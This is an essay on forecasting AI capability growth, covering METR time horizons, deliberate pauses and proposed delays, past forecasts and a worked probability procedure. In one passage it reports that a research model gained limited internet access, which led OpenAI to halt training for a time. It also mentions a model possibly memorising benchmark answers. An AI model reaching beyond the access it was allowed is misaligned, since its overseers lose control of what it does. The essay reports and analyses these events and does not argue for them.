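That unevenness limits how much the agents speed up research. Suppose a project has ten tasks that each take a person a day. If agents finish nine of them almost instantly, the project takes one day instead of ten. If they can do only seven, it takes three days. Progress on the type of task agents do worst can therefore matter more than their average progress. In September, OpenAI announced in *Research acceleration* (2026) that it had reached its goal of an automated "research intern" that can do well-defined tasks under direction. It added that overall progress probably wouldn't keep up with its measures of coding and experiments, because research has many possible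 bottlenecks. It aims to have an automated AI researcher by March 2028.

### Slowing down on purpose

People can also slow capability growth deliberately, as OpenAI briefly did twice in 2026. In August it announced a two-week pause in some of its reinforcement learning, Axios reported. It then stopped training and evaluating its most capable models from 20 September to 1 October after a research model gained limited access to the internet, as it explains in *Managing frontier AI risk* (2026).

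Neither pause would be visible on METR's chart. If horizons double every 110 days, an 11-day pause is a tenth of the doubling time and would leave the horizon about 7% shorter than it would have been. METR's margin of error for a single model is many times larger. Rivals can also keep advancing the frontier while one company pauses.

Longer delays would show. Dario Amodei, Anthropic's chief executive, called on 12 September for companies to slow the pace at which they improve their models, as Chan and Huamani (2026), in *Anthropic is rapidly accelerating AI development amid slowdown calls*, report. In *We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2* (2026), Amodei proposed legislation under which a company might have to wait 60 to 90 days before using a much stronger model to help build the next. If a new generation normally takes 180 days, a 75-day wait stretches that to 255. A doubling time of 3.6 months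 would become

3.6 × 255 ÷ 180 = 5.1 months

This assumes that the company makes no progress while it waits. It could keep working with its older models, so the real slowdown would be smaller.

Jakub Pachocki of OpenAI has proposed a different trigger. Companies would agree on limits based on pretraining loss and other measurements, and would not cross a limit until they could understand and monitor their models well enough. Kaplan welcomes shared measures but objects to basing a limit on loss. As oaoage summarises the objections, loss doesn't reflect gains from reinforcement learning, companies can shift it by changing how they train or test, and a limit might push them towards more reinforcement learning, which could be more dangerous. Lorica adds that companies could use the time spent waiting at a limit to find better training methods. Loss would then stay flat while capability kept rising,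 and anyone watching only loss would think the slowdown had worked.

Anthropic's policy also includes a threshold for the pace of progress. Cotra says the company will reach it when AI plausibly makes progress twice as fast as its best sustained rate before AI contributed much. Anthropic told investors that it "may imminently meet" this threshold, and Cotra thinks it already has. METR's *Review of the "Risks from automated R&D" section in Anthropic's Risk Report* (2026) agreed that the catastrophic risks from the company's July models were low, but found it plausible that the models had already crossed an early warning threshold.

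### What could fail before 2030

| Driver | How it could fail | First sign |
|---|---|---|
| Money | Revenue grows more slowly than spending | Companies cancel or postpone data centres |
| Power and chips | Suppliers can't expand fast enough | Longer waits for grid connections, higher prices for rented chips |
| Data | Fresh text runs short | Larger training runs cut the loss by less than the scaling law predicts |
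| Reinforcement learning | Its share of compute can't rise further | Gains shrink first on programming and mathematics |
| Methods | Ideas become harder to find | Matching last year's best model takes more than a third of its compute |
| Help from AI | Experiments or human decisions hold up the work | Agents finish more tasks, but the capability index rises no faster |
| Willingness | Laws or agreements impose delays | Longer gaps between a model's training and its use in research |

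The catch-up in reinforcement learning will probably end first, if it hasn't already. Growth in the power used by the largest training runs is also very likely to slow before 2030, because a 3.2-fold increase every year would soon require more electricity than the grid can supply. Data centres take a year or more to build, so a slowdown in money or power would show up in construction plans long before it affected a model's scores.

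Slower growth in compute would slow AI progress rather than stop it. If compute grew twofold a year instead of 4.5-fold and methods kept improving threefold, effective compute would grow sixfold a year instead of 13.5-fold. On a logarithmic scale, that is about 30% slower, and a 3.6-month doubling time would become about 5.2 months. AI could speed up research enough to make up the difference, but methods would have to improve almost sevenfold a year instead of threefold.

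## How should one judge whether a given AI capability curve will continue?

A forecaster who knows what could slow AI progress still has to estimate how likely a slowdown is in a given year. Past forecasts help with this, because many failed for reasons a careful forecaster can check.

### Forecasts that were too slow

On 14 January 2026 Ajeya Cotra predicted that the best time horizon on METR's software tasks would reach 24 hours by the end of the year, with a 60% chance of falling between 15 and 40 hours. The leading model at the time, Claude Opus 4.5, had a horizon of about five hours. Three weeks later Anthropic released Claude Opus 4.6, whose horizon METR estimated at about 12 hours. By 5 March Cotra thought her forecast was much too conservative. Opus 4.6 had solved 14 of METR's 19 longest tasks at least some of the time, and four of them reliably.

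Cotra underestimated the growth rate. Extrapolating the 2019 to 2025 trend gave slightly less than 20 hours, and Cotra added only a little in case the pace had risen. Reaching 40 hours, the top of the range, would have required three doublings in 13 months, or one every 4.3 months. Two weeks after the forecast, METR (2026) published almost exactly that rate for models released since 2023, so the growth Cotra had treated as fast was the recent trend.

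The replacement forecast, more than 100 hours by the end of 2026, may turn out too high. In November, the best models METR had tested could do tasks that take a person about 40 hours. One of them, GPT-6 Astra, came out in September. If the horizon doubles every 3.6 months from that release, it would reach about 80 hours by the end of December.

People who said that AI progress was stalling often had evidence of a narrower slowdown. In November 2024 Ilya Sutskever, a co-founder of OpenAI, told Reuters that the gains from scaling up pretraining had plateaued. OpenAI's own figures later supported this, since its pretraining loss barely changed between GPT-4 and GPT-5.2. AI as a whole had not stalled, however, because reasoning models were already improving it in another way.

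On METR's measure, GPT-5's time horizon was 77% longer than that of o3, released four months earlier. That measure therefore showed no slowdown when Gary Marcus suggested in September 2025, a month after GPT-5's disappointing launch, that AI might be levelling off. The S-curve that University of Pennsylvania researchers fitted in February 2026 failed because early data can't determine where such a curve will level off.

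### Forecasts that were too fast

Early in 2025, Ryan Greenblatt of Redwood Research saw fairly strong arguments that reinforcement learning would bring very fast progress, perhaps an eight-hour time horizon by August. GPT-5 came out that month with a horizon of just over two hours. In *My AGI timeline updates from GPT-5 (and 2025 so far)*, Greenblatt (2025) concluded that progress was perhaps 50% faster than its historical rate, without any very large jumps. Companies had greatly increased reinforcement learning, as expected, but the gains were smaller than the arguments suggested.

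Models first reached an eight-hour horizon with Opus 4.6, about six months later than the fast scenario predicted. If growth was steady between Opus 4.6 and GPT-6 Astra, models passed a 24-hour horizon around June 2026, about six months earlier than Cotra's slow forecast.

The AI Futures Project, a forecasting group that Daniel Kokotajlo founded after leaving OpenAI, has made forecasts that erred in both directions. Kokotajlo had a good record before that. *Introducing AI 2027*, on the blog Astral Codex Ten, calls a scenario he wrote in 2021 a "somewhat garbled but basically reasonable history" of the following four years. The blog's author, Scott Alexander, helped write the group's next scenario, so that praise isn't independent.

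*AI 2027* (Kokotajlo, Alexander and colleagues, 2025) described a scenario in which AI surpasses people during 2027. The forecasters considered 2027 the single most likely year, but their medians were later. Many readers mistook the scenario for a prediction that AI would probably surpass people by then. Someone can give 2027 a 20% chance, more than any other year, and still think the event will probably come after 2029.

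In February 2026, Lifland and Kokotajlo found in *Grading AI 2027's 2025 Predictions* that measurable progress had run at about 65% of the pace in the AI 2027 scenario, which they later raised to about 75%. The scenario's mid-2025 forecast for SWE-bench Verified, a test of fixing bugs in real software, was 85%, but the best actual score was 74.5%. The scenario also overestimated how much AI was already speeding up software research. Its forecast of $18 billion a year in revenue for OpenAI was slightly too low.

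By then Kokotajlo's median date for AI that could replace a company's programmers was 2029. The AI Futures Project's *Q1 2026 Timelines Update* (2026) moved it to mid-2028. In August, Lifland, Kokotajlo and Halstead moved their forecasts slightly earlier again in *Q2.5 2026 Timelines Update* (2026). They also stopped relying on time horizons alone, because nobody knows how long a horizon such an AI would need.

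In November, Lifland, Halstead and colleagues (2026) moved their forecasts much further in *Q3.5 Timelines Update*. All of them now expect AI that can replace the best human AI researchers in 2027, unless companies deliberately slow down. They calculated from METR's report on Anthropic that AI was making progress 1.7 times as fast as before. In August, even their most aggressive model had put the chance of such a speedup by November at less than 4%. If METR is right, the model badly underestimated how soon AI would help with research, but METR's best evidence is still secret.

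Frequent revisions aren't a fault in themselves. But if a group always revises its dates in the same direction, others can predict the next revision, and the group should have made it already.

Some of the worst forecasts were about driverless cars. In October 2016 Elon Musk said that a Tesla would drive itself from Los Angeles to New York by the end of 2017, and in April 2019 he promised more than a million robotaxis for the following year. Neither happened on time. People who made such forecasts treated a car that usually drives well as almost finished. Suppose a car needs a human to step in once every 1,000 miles to prevent a crash. American drivers have roughly one police-reported crash every 500,000 miles, so the car has to become 500 times as reliable to match them. If its error rate halves every year, that takes nine years.

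Arvind Narayanan and Sayash Kapoor have argued that safety also slowed the cars' learning, because developers couldn't let them practise freely in traffic the way a chess program practises against itself. The AI Futures Project's *AI As Profoundly Abnormal Technology* replies that teenagers learn to drive in a few months, so future AI might need much less practice. That is possible, but someone forecasting in 2016 had to take into account the learning methods available then.

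### The procedure

Each step below guards against at least one of these mistakes.

1. State the exact claim and its date. "AI will keep improving" can't fail, but "the best horizon on METR's tasks will be at least 130 hours in December 2027" can.
2. Check for a ceiling, both in the ability and in the test.
3. See which models are on the chart and which are missing, including failed products and models nobody has tested yet.
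4. Fit several curves to the older data and compare their forecasts with what happened next. A close fit to the data used to draw a curve is much weaker evidence.
5. List the inputs that produced the growth, and ask which of them could run short before the date in the claim.
6. Look for gains that can happen only once, and work out what growth would be without them.
7. Widen the range as the forecast reaches further ahead.
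8. Write down now which result would change the forecast, and by how much.

This order saves work. If scores on a test are already near the maximum, for example, there is little point in estimating next year's chip supply.

### METR's time horizon in December 2026

The forecast to judge is the best public model's 50% time horizon in December 2027, on the kind of tasks METR uses. The starting point is about 40 hours.

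| Doubling time | Growth in a year | Horizon in December 2027 |
|---|---|---|
| 3.6 months | 10-fold | 400 hours (10 working weeks) |
| 7 months | 3.3-fold | 130 hours (just over 3 working weeks) |
| No further growth | None | 40 hours (1 working week) |

The result will probably fall between these figures, so each pace needs a range. Growth of more than sixfold counts as the fast pace continuing, growth between twofold and sixfold as a return to roughly the slow pace, and growth of less than twofold as a stall.

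No known limit stops AI at 40 hours, but the test may run out of room. METR warned in May that measurements above 16 hours were unreliable on its older tasks. Joel Becker of METR said that adding or removing a single task might have moved the estimate for Opus 4.6 from about 14.5 hours to 8 or 20, as Lee (2026), in *Why it’s getting harder to measure AI performance*, reports. METR has since added longer tasks, but a horizon of 400 hours requires tasks of about that length. METR pays programmers at least $50 an hour, so having two people attempt each of 50 such tasks would cost at least

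2 × 50 × 400 × $50 = $2 million

Suitable tasks may also be rare. METR wouldn't count 1,000 one-hour mathematics problems as a 1,000-hour task, because 1,000 people could solve them at the same time. Cotra suspects that many projects lasting months are really collections of tasks lasting a few weeks. If so, models that can do a few weeks' work and keep good records might soon handle far longer projects, and the horizon could rise sharply. So this check doesn't favour slower growth, but METR may have no usable estimate in December 2027. The weights below assume it has one.

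METR's chart is also incomplete. It covers only public models, and as of mid-2026 METR had not published time horizons for Claude Opus 4.7, Grok 4.3 or GPT-5.5. Progress can appear to stall if the most capable model is missing from the chart. An apparent stall should therefore count as evidence of a slowdown only after METR has tested the newest main models from the leading companies.

The next step is to compare forecasts with later data. In January 2026 METR gave three doubling times, depending on how far back the data went. Starting from Opus 4.5's 320 minutes, each gives a forecast for September, about 300 days after that model's release:

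| Data used | Doubling time | Forecast for September 2026 |
|---|---|---|
| Models since 2019 | 196 days | 15 hours |
| Models since 2023 | 131 days | 26 hours |
| Models since 2024 | 89 days | 55 hours |

GPT-6 Astra's horizon was about 40 hours, which is between the last two forecasts and well over twice the first. The comparison is rough because METR changed its tasks during the year, but the error would have to be large for the seven-month trend to fit. On this evidence, a reasonable estimate is about a 70% chance of the fast pace, 20% of the slow pace and 10% of a stall. The estimate for a stall is based on the horizon having had one nearly flat year in roughly eight, after GPT-4.

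A stall is less likely because much of the computing power for 2027 is already under construction, and because several companies would have to get stuck at the same time. In 2023 one company was far ahead, so progress at the frontier depended on its next model. A shortage of computing power for experiments could still limit how much AI speeds up research. Davidson (2026), in *Updates from METR report*, argues that Anthropic's doubled pace rules out the strongest versions of this limit, but that such a shortage could still appear later. If it did, progress would more likely slow than stop.

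One-off gains are the best reason to expect slower growth. Reinforcement learning can't keep taking a larger share of computing power, and OpenAI can clear its backlog in pretraining only once. Suppose both gains run out in the middle of 2027 and the doubling time returns to seven months. The horizon would then grow by

2^(6/3.6 + 6/7) ≈ 5.8 times

over the year, just inside the slow range. A legal delay between generations of models, such as Dario Amodei has proposed, could have a similar effect. However, the slowdown that some forecasters expected for 2026 hasn't appeared, so it would be a mistake to move most of the weight.

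| Evidence included | More than 6-fold | 2-fold to 6-fold | Less than 2-fold |
|---|---|---|---|
| Past growth | 70% | 20% | 10% |
| Inputs for 2027 | 75% | 20% | 5% |
| One-off gains | 55% | 40% | 5% |

The last row is the forecast. These weights are judgements, and a careful reader could move ten points from one column to another. Lifland and colleagues would presumably put more weight on the first column, and much of that on growth far above tenfold.

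A matching 80% range for December 2027 runs from about 100 to 1,000 hours. The random-walk formula shows how much to widen it for December 2028. With seven years of data, the standard deviation of a two-year forecast is

√(2 + 4/7) ÷ √(1 + 1/7) = 1.5

times that of a one-year forecast. The error is in the logarithm of the horizon, so a range that spans a factor of 10 after one year spans a factor of 10^1.5, or about 32, after two. The two doubling times also drift apart. After two years the faster one gives about 4,000 hours, or two years of full-time work, and the slower one about 430.

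The forecast should change well before December. By June 2027 the fast pace would bring the horizon to about 127 hours and the slow one to 72, so 95 hours is a reasonable dividing line. Suppose METR has tested the main new models by then and the best is below 95 hours. Measurement error could produce that result even if the fast pace has continued, perhaps 20% of the time. The chance might be 75% at the slow pace and 95% in a stall. Multiplying each weight by the matching chance gives 11, 30 and 4.75, and dividing by their total gives the new weights:

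| | Fast pace | Slow pace | Stall |
|---|---|---|---|
| Before the result | 55% | 40% | 5% |
| After a result below 95 hours | 24% | 66% | 10% |

The forecast covers only tidy tasks that a program can score, whatever METR finds. Naam found far shorter time horizons for the work that employees at OpenAI and Google hand to AI, and those horizons need a separate forecast.

### A test with almost no room left

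MMLU is a multiple-choice test that covers subjects from history to genetics. Lee reports that about 6.5% of its questions contain errors, so an honest model can't score much above 93%. If the ceiling is 93.5%, the scores look like this:

| Model | Year of score | Score | Distance from the ceiling |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-3 | 2020 | 43.9% | 49.6 points |
| GPT-4 | 2023 | 86.4% | 7.1 points |
| GPT-4o | 2024 | 88.7% | 4.8 points |
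| GPT-4.1 | 2025 | 90.2% | 3.3 points |

Gains fell from about 14 points a year between the first two scores to about two points a year, while the distance from the ceiling shrank by roughly a third each time. A straight line through the first two scores would have passed 100% in 2024.

The second step is enough to conclude that this curve will certainly flatten, because at most about three points were left to gain after GPT-4.1. The third step shows that the flattening may never appear on the chart, since companies have stopped reporting their scores. A future score of 97% would be surprising, and the most likely explanation would be that the model had memorised the official answers, including the wrong ones. None of this affects the forecast for time horizons, although many of the same models appear on both charts.

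### Work that people have to judge

METR's staff also judge how well models design new tests of AI. None of the designs was useful in November 2026, according to Newsroom America, though METR rated the best borderline. A suitable claim is that the staff will find at least one useful by December 2027.

The fourth step yields nothing, because there are only two verbal grades to go on. The fifth suggests slower growth than in programming, where reinforcement learning is easier to use. But the best designs are already near the bar, and METR's staff need to like only one. Success by the date seems perhaps 70% likely, but nobody can give a doubling time or say much about 2029. If two more generations of models stay at "borderline", the estimate should fall below 50%.

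Better data would help more than better curve fitting. METR could mix designs by people and by models, hide who made each one, and have the same staff score them every six months. For conceptual reasoning, testers already have a set of arguments rated by people, which METR (2026) used as one of five tasks when it examined Claude Opus 5.5 before release. Researchers can plot how closely a model's ratings match people's. This measure also creates a new ceiling, because a model that judged the arguments better than the raters did would lose points wherever it disagreed with them.
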